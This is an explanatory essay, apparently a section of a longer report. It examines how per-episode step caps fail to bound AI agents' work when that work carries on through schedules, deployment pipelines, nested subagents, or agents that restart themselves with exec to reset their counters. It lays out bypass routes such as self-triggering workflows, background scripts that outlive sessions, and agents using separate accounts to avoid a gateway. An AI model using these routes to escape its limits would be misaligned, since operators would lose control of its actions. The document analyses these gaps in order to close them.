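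Some software instead turns an agent's work into fixed code. *Scheduler & Agent Tools*, a documentation page for a small open-source project, describes a tool called distill_flow that converts the tool calls from a conversation into a workflow. A scheduler can then replay the workflow, so the model only has to work out the procedure once. This would suit a monthly report drawn from a spreadsheet whose layout never changes. If somebody moved a column, the workflow could repeat the same mistake every month.

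Claude Code also has a mixed option, the Monitor tool. It runs a background script and passes each line of its output to the model, so the model makes a decision only when the script prints something. For the deployment check, the script could send one message at the end instead of a schedule running the model hundreds of times.

Another weakness of scheduled prompts is that the model reads logs, review comments and messages from other programs, any of which could contain instructions planted by an outsider. Fixed scripts mostly avoid this problem. When another program starts a cloud task, Anthropic's software labels the accompanying text as untrusted and adds a note that the model should not follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows it. The label should help, but it still depends on the model complying on each run, and a frequent job has many runs.

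### A budget for every run

Companies that build their own products on Claude can use Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agents. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reported that the service added schedules in a public beta on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a "scheduled deployment" combines an agent, an environment, a first message and a cron expression, and starts a new session each time it fires. An organisation can have up to 1,000 of them. If all of them ran every five minutes, they would start 288,000 sessions a day, though Anthropic also limits how fast an organisation can start sessions.

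Developers can set a spending cap, but it applies to each run separately. With a $20 cap, a weekly scan could cost about $1,040 a year. A job that runs every five minutes could cost up to 2,016 × $20 = $40,320 a week without any run exceeding its budget. The Claude Agent SDK keeps a running total within a conversation, but here each run opens a new session, so the total restarts at zero. Anyone who wants a weekly or monthly limit has to set it somewhere else.

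An operator can stop a deployment by pausing or archiving it. Pausing prevents future scheduled runs, and the schedule can later resume without making up the runs it missed. Archiving ends the schedule permanently. Pausing doesn't stop a session that is already running, so an operator who pauses a misbehaving job at 10:02 still has to deal with the session that started at 10:00.

The service records every attempt to start a run. If a run can't start because someone has archived the environment it needs, the service records the failure and pauses the deployment. If someone deletes the agent, the service archives the deployment the next time the schedule fires. These rules stop schedules that no longer work, but not schedules that still work after their purpose has ended.

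### Heartbeats and a ledger

OpenClaw, the program behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, can start an agent on a timer in two ways. A cron job runs at times set in advance, either in the agent's main conversation or in a separate session. A heartbeat is a periodic turn in the main conversation, when the agent can also learn about work that has finished elsewhere.

OpenClaw's *Background tasks* describes a ledger that records detached work. Every cron job run and every subagent creates an entry, which shows whether the run is waiting, in progress or finished, and how it ended. If the software loses track of a run for more than five minutes, it normally marks the run as lost. An audit command reports problems such as runs still going after 30 minutes, and an operator can cancel runs from the ledger.

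The ledger is much better than searching a machine for stray processes, but it has gaps. Heartbeats and ordinary chat turns create no entries, so the two endless scripts that Ash started in a chat would probably not have appeared, though Flux's polling job would have left an entry every time it ran. The cron system handles its own messages, so by default the ledger sends no notifications about cron runs, and someone has to check it.

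Each ledger entry records one run, and the schedule is stored separately, so cancelling a run presumably leaves the next one in place. OpenClaw also deletes most entries seven days after the run ends. A job that runs once a month would be missing from the ledger for about three weeks out of four, and an operator would need to check the list of cron jobs to find it.

### Designs with no last run

In the examples so far, a schedule repeats one task. Some developers now build an entire agent around repeated waking, with no planned end to its work. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (13 November 2026) explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens, and so "is not actually 'always on'". An event wakes the agent, which completes a run, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely.

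The guide lists five parts that surround the ordinary agent loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for delivering results. The inbox is a persistent list of events, usually stored in a database. Without one, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Because the event is still in the inbox when the software restarts, a crash that would have ended a background script only delays an always-on agent.

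*Long-running agents*, from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a similar design in which agents are "durable identities, not always-on processes". Their data and schedules survive restarts, but variables and timers held only in memory are lost. Killing the process was enough to stop the scripts in the previous section, but here it would leave the schedule intact, and the agent would wake again at the next scheduled time.

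Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in these agents to better judgement in recent models and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. A spending cap therefore does less to limit how often an agent wakes, since the same money now buys several times as many runs.

In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to describe what such an agent is for. They distinguish a long task, which has one objective and ends when the agent achieves it or fails, from a long-lived setting, such as an office with its staff, files and rules, which continues through many tasks. They call a task episodic if it gives the user an immediate result, such as a report. A lifecycle task maintains conditions for future work, for example by correcting a preference that will apply to all future reports.

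Both kinds of task are bounded and have their own completion criteria, so a step cap fits them well, but the service they make up is unbounded. A lifecycle task can also change how the agent handles everything that follows. Dou and colleagues describe an agent that keeps failing to submit expense reports after a website changes its layout, and so starts a task to revise its own procedure. They propose that before adopting the new procedure, the agent test it on reports that used to work, and that it keep the old one as a fallback. For such changes, checking what an episode leaves behind seems more useful than limiting its length.

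Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, present a working agent system that keeps an "agenda" of future commitments. When an item comes due, the system opens a full session with its own record, then sends the results to a chosen place or, if the user prefers, doesn't show them. One recurring item wakes a hidden agent that organises the system's knowledge, makes plans and sometimes contacts others. Nie and colleagues call this autonomy "scheduled, explicit, and bounded".

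"Bounded" here mostly means that an operator can see what triggers a session, how it is going and where its output will appear. That visibility is valuable, but it does not limit the number of sessions. The experiments test whether the system improves with experience, not whether the agenda makes it easier to control. *Agents in the Large* is a conceptual framework, so neither paper provides evidence about how often recurring work goes wrong.

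### Recurring work and its owner

Much useful work, such as monitoring servers and updating software, has no natural end. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that Rakuten uses scheduled agents to watch production logs and prepare weekly or monthly reports, and that Browserbase uses one to check that a public catalogue is still accurate. The main effect of ending these jobs after seven days would be that someone had to restart them.

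*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a smaller arrangement. Five times a day, a Mac mini starts a Claude Code session that works on eight of Holloran's code repositories, for a total of roughly 750 sessions over the five months. The agent sorts reported issues, repairs failing tests, updates dependencies and builds features requested the night before. It submits its work as pull requests, which Holloran reviews and merges. If he stopped reviewing, the main code would stay unchanged and he could easily notice the growing backlog of pull requests.

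Many recurring jobs lack an arrangement like this. Each Claude Code cloud task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues, and its commits and messages appear under that person's name. Suppose an engineer creates a nightly task that labels new bug reports and assigns them to staff, then moves to another team. The task can keep running as long as the engineer's subscription and GitHub connection last, and colleagues would see assignments that appear to come from someone who no longer works on the project. The owner of the company's account could intervene, but the switch Anthropic describes turns off scheduled tasks for every member.

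The run history might not reveal the problem either. A status of "succeeded" means the session ended without a reported failure, and a job could show that status every night for a year while the problem continues. Nie and colleagues warn of background activity that builds up with no clear place for its results, and a job whose results nobody reads seems the most likely to be forgotten.

A longer expiry with a renewal request might be a reasonable compromise for durable jobs. The software could prompt a named person every 90 days, say, to confirm that a task is still needed, and prompt a colleague if that person doesn't reply. If nobody replies, whether to stop the task depends on the job. Stopping a redundant labelling task does no harm, but a nightly security check that lapses while its owner is on leave could do more harm than one that runs for too long.

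## Deployments and automated pipelines set off by one action

An automated pipeline starts when something changes, most often the code in a shared repository, whereas a scheduled job starts at a set time. Software teams use pipelines so that nobody has to test, build and install each new version by hand. When an agent makes such a change, that one step can start all of this work on machines the agent never accesses.

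### From a commit to a live service

GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, runs pipelines through GitHub Actions. A team writes a workflow, a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. The jobs usually run on temporary machines called runners. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers Lambda, which runs a customer's uploaded function whenever a request or another event arrives. AWS (2025) announced a direct connection between GitHub Actions and Lambda in August 2025.

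In a short example from AWS's *Using GitHub Actions to deploy Lambda functions*, a push (an upload of commits) to the `main` branch starts a workflow. The workflow copies the repository to a runner, obtains AWS credentials and replaces the function's code with the contents of a folder. Most teams would add tests and a build before the deployment.

Suppose an agent with a cap of 20 steps changes how such a function calculates shipping prices for an online shop, and pushes the commit on step 12:

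| Event | Where it happens | Agent steps used |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent pushes a commit to main | The agent's machine | One |
| GitHub finds a workflow that matches the push and starts a job | GitHub's servers | None |
| The job copies the code, tests it and builds it | A runner | None |
| The job obtains AWS credentials and uploads the new code | The same runner | None |
| The function calculates prices for customers | AWS's servers | None, however many requests arrive |

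The agent might take a few more steps to check whether the deployment worked, but the deployment doesn't depend on them. If the cap ended the loop straight after the push, customers would still get the new prices a few minutes later. A failing test would normally stop the deployment, but this only protects against mistakes that somebody wrote a test for.

The agent in this example never holds the AWS credentials, because AWS gives them to the workflow. In the PocketOS case, checking what the agent's token could reach would have revealed the danger. Here the agent needs only permission to push to main, and a reviewer would have to read the workflow files to learn that this permission also lets it change a live service. If a person must merge each change, as Holloran requires, the agent's commit isn't deployed until that person decides to merge it.

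Once deployed, the function can answer requests until someone removes it. It may have a function URL, a web address that never changes, according to AWS's *Creating and managing Lambda function URLs*. The address stays until someone explicitly deletes it, which AWS's *delete_function_url_config* describes as irreversible. According to AWS's *Lambda Event Function runtimes*, customers can keep running a function "indefinitely" after AWS stops supporting its language version, although an expired certificate or a similar fault may eventually break it. AWS plans to support functions written for Python 3.14 until June 2029.

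Reverting the agent's commit would not remove the service either. The revert is another push to main, so it would start the workflow again and deploy the old code.

Lambda's time limit applies to each call. The limit was 60 seconds in 2014 and 15 minutes from 2018, and AWS doubled it to 30 minutes in November 2026. AWS (2026) allows up to 90 minutes for certain calls on a version of the service called Managed Instances. A price calculation takes a fraction of a second, so a function could answer millions of requests without any call coming near these limits.

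### How much one push can start

A workflow can respond to many events besides a push, including a new release, a new issue or a label on an issue. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a workflow runs whenever someone opens or labels an issue. Opening one issue with two labels starts three runs, one for opening the issue and one for each label. Filters can limit a trigger to certain cases, such as pushes that change a particular folder.

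GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* says that a push can start a workflow that exists only on a side branch. An agent whose credentials let it edit workflow files could therefore add a new workflow and start it with a single push.

Each job can run for up to six hours on GitHub's own machines, or five days on a machine that the customer supplies. GitHub cancels a whole run after 35 days, including any time spent waiting. A feature called a matrix repeats a job with different settings, such as several operating systems, and can create up to 256 jobs in one run. One push that starts one such run could use

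256 × 6 = 1,536 machine-hours,

or 64 days of computing. On the free plan, which allows 20 standard jobs at once, the run would take more than three days. Ordinary test suites use nothing like this much, but the calculation gives a finite *b* for one run, in the terms of the bound from the first section. There is no such figure for the service that the run deploys.

A run can also pause for up to 30 days while it waits for someone to approve a deployment, so an agent's commit might reach customers four weeks after the episode ended. The delay itself is harmless, and the approval is one of the few points in the chain where a person decides whether to continue.

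An agent can create recurring work by committing a scheduled GitHub workflow to the repository's default branch, usually main. The shortest interval is five minutes. In a public repository, GitHub automatically disables scheduled workflows after 60 days without repository activity. By then a five-minute schedule could have started 17,280 runs (288 a day), or somewhat fewer, because GitHub delays and sometimes drops scheduled runs at busy times.

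The 60-day rule stops schedules in abandoned projects. It does little about a forgotten schedule in an active project, because other people's work keeps the repository active, and GitHub describes no equivalent rule for private repositories. Removing someone from an organisation also doesn't stop the scheduled workflows that run under their name, as long as their account remains active. Notifications go to whoever last edited the schedule, who may be the person who left.

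### Rules against workflows that start themselves

A workflow that runs on every push, writes a new build number into a file and pushes the file would trigger itself without end. Each run might last 20 seconds, so the six-hour limit would never apply.

GitHub prevents this loop with a temporary token, called GITHUB_TOKEN, that it gives to every workflow run. Most events caused with that token start no new workflow, so adding the build number to the repository doesn't trigger another run. Two kinds of event are exempt because they exist to start workflows on request, so a workflow with the right permission could still use one of them to start itself again.

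Pull requests are a partial exception to the rule against loops. If a workflow opens or updates one with its own token, GitHub prepares the usual runs but holds them until a person with write access approves. Before June 2026 the rule blocked those runs entirely, so people could accidentally merge untested code, as GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains.

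A developer can avoid the token rule by giving the workflow a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity. GitHub suggests this for people who want one workflow to trigger another, but a personal token would make the build-number workflow loop.

GitHub has a separate rule for workflows that start when another workflow starts or finishes. It allows three levels after the first. If workflows A to F are set up so that each starts the next, B, C and D run after A, but E and F do not. The limit applies to the length of the chain, regardless of which agent or person started A.

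### When an agent does the pushing

GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot pushes changes, a person must approve any workflows before they run, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval delays the test results Copilot needs to correct its work. Repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

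An agent on a developer's laptop often pushes commits with the developer's credentials. GitHub then has no obvious way to distinguish the agent's commits from the developer's, and the workflows start without extra approval.

Agents can also run inside a workflow. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes how mentioning @claude in a comment triggers a workflow that starts Claude Code on a runner to carry out the request. A developer can cap the agent's steps here too. By default the agent acts through the Claude GitHub App, so its commits can start other workflows. If tests don't run on Claude's commits, Anthropic advises developers to stop giving the agent GITHUB_TOKEN.

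This advice is reasonable, since a team needs to test what the agent writes, but following it exempts the agent's commits from GitHub's main rule against loops. As a separate check, Anthropic's software won't start Claude when a bot caused the event, unless the developer has put that bot on a list. This makes it hard for Claude to keep restarting itself, but a commit can still start a test suite or, if it reaches main, a deployment. An agent capped at 10 steps could push five commits and start five test runs, each with its own six-hour limit.

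### A count that travels with the event

Lambda functions can also start themselves. AWS gives the example of a function that takes a message from a queue, processes it and mistakenly sends the result back to the same queue. The new message starts the function again. If each call takes a second, the function runs 86,400 times a day, and the customer pays for every call.

Lambda detects such loops by keeping a count in the event. When the first message arrives, Lambda adds hidden tracing data to it. The function sends its result through an AWS library, which copies the tracing data into the new message and raises the count by one. An AWS post gives the sample `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`, where the first part identifies the function and the 5 means that the same original event has led to five calls. After about 16 calls in one chain, Lambda blocks the next one.

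Internet packets have long carried a similar number, which each router lowers by one so that a misdirected packet can't circulate forever.

Lambda recursive loop detection is free and on by default. AWS (2023) released the first version in July 2023, covering loops among Lambda functions and two messaging services, SQS and SNS. AWS (2024) added the file-storage service S3 in October 2024. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* now also lists custom event buses in EventBridge, a service that routes events between programs. AWS (2026) extended the feature to all of its commercial regions on 31 August 2026.

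Unlike a step cap, which is stored in the agent's software, Lambda's count is stored in the message, so it reaches whichever machine handles the message next and still works if the agent that deployed the function finished months ago. GitHub's token rule tracks causes more simply, by identifying events that came from a workflow and usually preventing them from starting anything more.

### A looping function and a healthy service

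If an agent deploys the faulty queue function, Lambda counts each pass through the loop and stops it after about 16 calls, or 16 seconds at one call a second. The message may remain in the queue after that, because the queue can keep resending it to Lambda until the queue's own retry limit is reached, but Lambda won't run the function.

Suppose the agent instead deploys the shipping-price function, and the shop receives one order a minute for a year. The function runs 525,600 times. Each order is a new event with its own count, so no chain is longer than one call and loop detection never triggers. This is correct, since there is no loop. Detection also wouldn't trigger if the shop had closed and every request came from an automated scanner, because the length of a chain doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the service.

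Whether Lambda would stop the five-minute script from the first section depends on what triggers each run. If the script ran as a Lambda function that sent itself a delayed message after each request, Lambda would stop it after about 80 minutes. If a timer started the function every five minutes, each run would begin a new chain, and the function would send all 105,000 requests in a year. The receiving service would get the same requests from both versions until the first one stopped.

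Some useful programs loop on purpose. A function might fetch one page of results from an outside service, then send itself a message to fetch the next. If there are 40 pages, loop detection will stop it less than halfway through. AWS lets developers turn off loop detection for an individual function but recommends avoiding designs that need this.

### Where the count gets lost

Lambda can detect a loop only if every part of the loop passes on the count. AWS says Lambda can't currently detect a loop in which a function changes a record in the AWS database DynamoDB and the change starts the function again. Lambda also misses the loop if the function uses a version of the AWS library that is too old to update the count.

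A chain can also grow wide before it grows long. If the faulty function sent two messages each time, each would presumably carry its own copy of the count. The number of calls would double at every level, and 16 levels would allow

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 calls

before Lambda had blocked every branch.

Loops that cross from one company's systems to another's are even harder to detect. For example, a workflow might deploy a function and then call it to check that it works. The function records the result by using a personal access token to commit a file to the workflow's repository. That commit starts the workflow, which deploys and calls the function again. GitHub isn't one of the services that pass on Lambda's count, and the personal token avoids GitHub's rule, so each cycle would look like an ordinary deployment in both systems.

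For loops that Lambda can't detect, AWS recommends alarms on unusual numbers of calls and on spending. These alarms work regardless of what caused the calls, so they could catch the database loop and perhaps the GitHub loop, if it ran fast enough to stand out. A person still has to respond, for example by setting the limit on simultaneous copies of the function to zero, which blocks all further calls. When Lambda does stop a loop, its email warning can take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

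## Subagents and their separate limits

A subagent makes new decisions in its own loop, whereas a deployment pipeline runs prewritten code. A step cap normally applies to a single agent, and each new agent starts counting from zero, unlike Lambda's count, which is passed along with each event.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends that newcomers begin with the "orchestrator-subagent pattern", in which a lead agent, also called the parent, starts and manages specialised subagents.

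### What a subagent receives

Suppose a user asks Claude Code why an online shop's checkout page is slow, and the main agent hands off the search through the server logs. It calls a tool named Agent with a prompt describing the task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation. It doesn't see what the user said or which files the main agent has read, so the prompt has to include any relevant details. The software adds the subagent's standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files. The subagent then runs its own loop and returns a report.

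This mainly saves space. The logs might fill tens of thousands of tokens, but only the summary enters the main conversation. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

Subagents get most of the main agent's tools. An ordinary background subagent has the shell but not the tools for scheduling prompts, so it could start the five-minute script from the first section but can't create a `/loop` job. Anthropic notes that a background command can keep running after the subagent's turn ends. Members of an "agent team", a group of sessions that the main agent supervises, keep the scheduling tools.

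A subagent also inherits the main conversation's permission settings unless its definition specifies others, and the software does not always apply those. When a background subagent needs approval for an action, the request appears in the user's main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, that permission also covers the main agent, which a user thinking only about the log search might not expect.

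### One task or a standing role

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) formally models agents that create other agents. Each new subagent has a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. Its lifespan is either one-time, for a single or bounded task, or persistent, for a long-running responsibility such as monitoring.

The log-searching subagent runs once and inherits little beyond the prompt the main agent wrote. A Claude Code fork inherits everything but can be just as short-lived. A step cap suits both, because the task should end anyway and the cap only matters if something goes wrong. A persistent subagent may receive one task after another. If each task starts a new episode, a cap on each episode doesn't limit the subagent's total work.

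A subagent created for one task can become persistent without anyone having decided that it should. Claude Code lets the main agent resume most finished subagents with their full history, so a subagent created for a single log search could end up handling every question about the logs for the rest of the session.

Some evidence favors one-time subagents for reasons other than limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tool calls, with defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

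By default in the model, an agent with the power to terminate others may terminate the subagents it started directly, and the main agent may terminate any agent in the tree. If a subagent finishes before the ones it started, only the main agent still has authority over them.

### When the parent finishes first

Claude Code usually runs subagents in the background. The main agent continues other work and receives each subagent's report later as a notification. The main agent's episode can therefore end while a subagent is still working, so the subagent counts as detached work.

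The rules differ for subagents that start their own subagents. In an interactive terminal session, the parent subagent waits for their results before it finishes. In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can change a setting so that the parent doesn't wait. If a nested subagent then outlasts its parent, it reports to the main conversation.

Anthropic describes subagents as working within a single session, so they should end sooner than a cloud task or a deployed function. But a script that a subagent started might survive the session, as the test processes in the Cursor reports did.

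### How 20 steps become 420

In Claude Code, a parent agent hands off a task through a tool call, which presumably uses one of the parent's steps no matter how many the subagent takes. The same should hold in OpenAI's library when one agent calls another as a tool, since a turn there includes its tool calls.

Suppose that every agent may take 20 steps and start four subagents, and that nesting stops two layers below the first agent. The first agent starts 4 subagents, and those start 16 more, which gives

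1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, and 21 × 20 = 420 steps.

No agent exceeds its cap. More generally, if each agent may take *N* steps and start *k* subagents, with *d* layers below the first agent, the total is at most

*N* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ).

This total grows in proportion to the cap but exponentially with depth. Halving the cap from 20 steps to 10 halves the total from 420 to 210, while removing the bottom layer of subagents instead cuts it to 100.

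Some other rule has to limit each agent to four subagents, because the step cap doesn't. An agent could start one subagent on each of its first 19 steps and use the 20th to answer. Two layers of subagents started this way would bring the total to 1 + 19 + 361 = 381 agents and 7,620 steps. The total could be higher if an agent could start several subagents in one step.

Claude Code has several limits of its own:

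| What the limit covers | Setting | What it leaves open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Steps taken by one subagent | Optional | The parent can resume the subagent to continue the work |
| Layers below the main conversation | Three by default | The number of subagents in each layer |
| Subagents running at once | 20 by default | Others can start as these finish |
| Subagents started during a session | No limit | |

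When a subagent reaches its own step limit, the software returns its output marked as partial. The main agent can then resume the subagent, but this would be of little use unless the subagent received more steps. If it receives a full new allowance, the main agent can double the subagent's total steps by using one of its own.

The 21-agent tree has 20 subagents, which is exactly the default limit on how many can run at once. With the default three layers, the same branching would give 85 agents and 1,700 steps, and many subagents would have to wait for others to finish. The limit on simultaneous subagents mainly controls speed. At 15 seconds a step, one loop can take 5,760 steps a day, and 20 subagents together can take 115,200. Resuming a finished subagent doesn't check the limit, so the number running can rise above 20.

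The depth limit withholds the Agent tool from subagents in the bottom layer. A fork in that layer is still shown the tool, but calling it returns an error. Bottom-layer subagents may still have a shell, from which they could presumably start a separate Claude Code session if the permission rules allowed it. That session would have its own three layers, so an operator who wants a firm depth limit would need to block this route too.

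### One budget for the whole tree

With a shared budget, all the agents would share one counter. The software subtracts one from the counter before any agent calls its model, and stops every loop when the counter reaches zero. With a budget of 20, the whole tree of agents takes at most 20 steps, whether the first agent takes them all or divides them among ten subagents. The bound from the first section, *N* × *b*, then covers the whole tree, provided that each step has limited effects, but it still does not cover a script running in the background.

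A shared budget of 20 steps would be too few for the 21-agent tree. The first agent uses one step to start four subagents, and each of those uses one to start four more. This leaves 15 steps for the 16 agents in the bottom layer, so one of them never runs, and no agent has a step left to read the results. If every agent gets two steps, one to call tools or start subagents and one to report, the tree needs 42. A shared budget of 100 would leave another 58 for whichever branches prove difficult.

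Subagents that share a budget can also run out of steps when the budget looks large enough. Suppose four subagents draw on one counter and the first gets stuck rerunning a failing test. It may use up the steps that the other three needed, even though each would have finished quickly. Per-agent caps prevent this, because a stuck agent can waste only its own allowance. The software could instead divide the budget in advance, so that a parent with 20 steps keeps four and gives four to each of its four subagents. The total stays at 20, but one subagent may stop with its work half done while another finishes with steps left over. Returning unused steps to the parent would help, but it would require more bookkeeping.

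The agents also need a consistent count. If one step remains and four agents read the counter at the same moment, each may take another step, putting the tree three steps over its limit. A database can prevent this by handling the requests one at a time. The delay would be small compared with a model call, but every agent would depend on the counter. If it failed, the operator would have to choose between stopping all the agents and letting them run uncounted.

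Spending limits already work across a tree of agents. The dollar cap in the Claude Agent SDK includes subagents, and subagents in Claude Code draw on the same usage allowance as the main conversation. Money is probably a better unit than steps for a shared budget, since a step in which a small model reads one file shouldn't count the same as a step in which a large model reads fifty. But a large tree could use up the allowance the user needed for an unrelated task.

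I would give all the agents a shared budget and also cap each agent's share, so that one stuck agent cannot use up the whole budget.

### Fifty subagents for a simple query

Anthropic ran into the problem of too many subagents while developing the Research feature of its Claude assistant. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, saves the plan and starts subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish, then decides whether to start more. Another agent adds the citations at the end.

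Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. They also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. Capping the lead agent's steps would not reliably have prevented it from starting 50 subagents, because a model can request many tool calls in one step. Claude Code currently allows 20 subagents to run at once by default, so it would refuse the 21st but let the agent start the rest as earlier ones finished.

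Anthropic mostly relied on better prompts. Its engineers wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions for matching effort to the question:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

Under these rules, a comparison takes 20 to 60 tool calls. Fifty subagents making ten calls each would use 500 calls on a question that needs at most ten.

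The engineers also taught the lead agent to write fuller instructions. At first it might tell subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. In one case, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each subagent now gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and task boundaries. Vague instructions waste steps, and no cap can detect this waste, because each of two agents running the same search looks normal on its own.

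These remedies address the cause, the model's poor judgment of how much effort was required, but they are only advice to the model. Anthropic says the rules helped prevent agents from putting too much effort into simple queries but doesn't report how often this happened before or after, so it is hard to tell how much the prompts alone achieved. The post also mentions explicit guardrails against agents "spiraling out of control" but doesn't describe them.

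In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat. A multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On an internal test of research tasks, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone.

Much of that advantage may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of a team to the extra tokens it can use on a problem. Holding a tree to one agent's budget might therefore remove most of its benefit, which is a serious argument against doing so. It is a weaker argument against shared budgets in general, because an operator who expects a team to use four times as many tokens as one agent can set the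 shared budget at that level, and a runaway set of 50 subagents would still hit it.

Whether to use many subagents also depends on the task. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers thought that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research did. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) explains when developers should use fewer subagents and how to move the subagents' work back into the main loop.

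### A thousand agents for 28.7 hours

The newer models can use far larger teams productively. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September 2026, using dozens of agents, a researcher's direction and a platform built for this kind of mathematics. That took 11 days and roughly 6 billion output tokens. The team of 1,000 took 28.7 hours and a third as many tokens, or about 2 million per agent.

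The comparison somewhat favors the larger team, which started with 47 proved lemmas from the September project and a list of 60 statements to prove. But that team worked without the special platform or a researcher steering it. It was more than ten times as large and used fewer tokens, so the number of agents alone is evidently a poor guide to token use.

Anthropic's staff set the size of this team at one lead agent and 999 helpers, and told the lead to divide up the problem. In the Research feature, by contrast, the lead agent decided how many subagents to start. In the tree calculation, this team is one layer with *k* = 999. A cap of 20 steps per agent would have allowed 20,000 steps in total, but probably would have stopped every agent long before it finished anything useful.

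The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished proofs, so that they would not repeat one another's work. Martin says the team chose an ordinary SQL database partly because it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. A shared step counter would also need to handle that many simultaneous writes, so coordinating a shared budget looks manageable even at this scale.

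At first the agents shared one machine, which began to have problems at about 100 agents. Staff had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent a separate virtual machine removed this accidental limit on the size of the team. Scaling up a system this way can leave it with no limit if nobody has set one deliberately.

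Time mattered more than steps in this experiment. The software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going. Anthropic's staff seem to have worried that the lead would stop too early, whereas step caps prevent an agent from running too long.

The staff also restricted what each action could do. The agents had no internet connection. A classifier screened each command and file change in advance, and a second monitor separately reviewed the team's actions. These measures apply equally to every agent. They reduce *b*, the effect of one step in the bound from the first section, which matters a great deal when *N* is large.

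Each agent could reach the outside only through a gateway, which passed its requests to the model, the code repository and the database. An operator could presumably stop all 1,000 agents from making decisions by closing the gateway. Scripts already running would continue inside the virtual machines, but without a connection to anything else.

### An agent that replaces itself

A step cap can fail even for a single agent if the agent can restart its own software. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents a system that shows this clearly, although it was built for other reasons. The system runs every agent as an ordinary Unix process. The model runs remotely, while the process on the user's machine keeps the conversation and carries out the model's requests. The model has four tools, named after Unix operations: `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts child agents, `exec` replaces the agent with a fresh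 copy, and `exit` ends it.

In one trial, an agent had eight steps to search 1,000 files for one with unusual contents. It used the first step to look at the folder structure. On the second, it used `fork` to start ten child agents, each searching a different part of the files, and some of these started 25 more in total. This made 36 agents on three levels, which could have taken 288 steps altogether if each had the same limit of eight. The agent started the others because eight steps were too few for the search. An agent short of steps might choose a background script for the same reason.

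The `exec` tool creates no new agent. Unix replaces the program running inside the process and clears the process's memory. The process keeps its number, its parent, its open files and its environment variables, which are short named settings that a program can pass to its successor. A Quine agent can therefore write down its progress, call `exec`, and continue the same task with an empty conversation.

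Ke designed this feature for tasks too long to fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In a retrieval test with about 178,000 tokens of material, an agent replaced itself nine times and still gave the right answer. Quine succeeded on all eight such tests, which varied in length, while loading the full text into a single conversation failed on five. The sample is small, but the results suggest the feature is useful.

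It also undermines any limit whose count sits in the process's memory. Suppose the cap is eight and an agent calls `exec` on its eighth step. The memory is cleared, the count goes with it, and the fresh copy has eight more steps. After *r* replacements the agent can have taken

8 × (*r* + 1) steps,

so nine replacements would allow 80. A limit on the number of processes wouldn't help, since there is only ever one.

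Ke doesn't state that the count restarts. But in the library search, some child agents saved notes that included the next action to take, then called `exec` as they approached their step limits. Those notes would have been pointless if the fresh copies had no steps left.

Storing the count somewhere more durable helps only partly. An environment variable survives `exec`, but each child agent gets a separate copy, so no copy includes the steps taken in other branches. A file could hold one total for the whole tree, though an agent with a shell might be able to edit it. A deadline that a supervising program attaches to the process ID would survive `exec`, because the ID doesn't change, but it would not cover the agent's children unless the supervisor tracked them too.

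Counting requests to the model seems more reliable. Every step by any copy of the agent needs a request, so a gateway outside the agents' control could keep a single total for the whole tree of agents. It would also count requests from agents started without `fork`, which is possible because Quine is an ordinary command-line program that an agent can launch by typing its name in the shell. The gateway would have to be the only route to a model, since an agent with a separate account and an open internet connection could bypass it.

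## Tests of cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks

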